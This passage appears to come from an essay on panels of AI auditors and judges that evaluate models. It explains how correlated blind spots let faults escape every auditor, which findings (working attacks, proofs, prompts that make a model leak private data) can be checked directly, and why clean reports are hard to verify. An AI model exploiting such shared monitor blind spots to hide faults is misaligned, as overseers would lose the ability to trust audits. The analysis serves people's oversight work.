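How much correlated errors matter also depends on what the auditors report. If one auditor finds a fault and can prove it, the others don't need to agree, so the danger is that all of them miss it. Suppose three auditors each miss 30% of faults. If they miss them independently, only 2.7% of faults escape all three. But if 20% of faults are invisible to every model, and each auditor independently misses one in eight of the rest, each still misses 30% overall, while about 20% escape all three. Hiring ten auditors instead of three would hardly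 reduce this figure.

Many findings can be proved without trusting any AI judge. If an auditor reports a security flaw, an engineer can run the attack. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, and a person can compare a quotation with its source. If an auditor claims that a certain request makes a model reveal private data, anyone with access to the model can send the request and read the reply. It makes sense to collect all the auditors' findings of this kind and check each one, because a majority vote would discard any that only one auditor had noticed.

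Other findings can only be partly checked. A reviewer can confirm that a model gave a particular answer, but must still judge whether the answer is manipulative or dangerous. Kohli's results apply most directly to this second step, where several AI judges may share a view that most people would reject.

A report that nothing is wrong is the hardest kind to check, as the IMF's reassurances about American banks showed in 2007. No test can prove that a model has no hidden faults. Testers can plant faults to measure how often a panel misses problems of a known kind, and auditors can list what they examined so that others can look elsewhere. Beyond that, readers of a clean report have to trust the auditors' judgement, and this is where the number of companies behind the report is most likely to mislead them.
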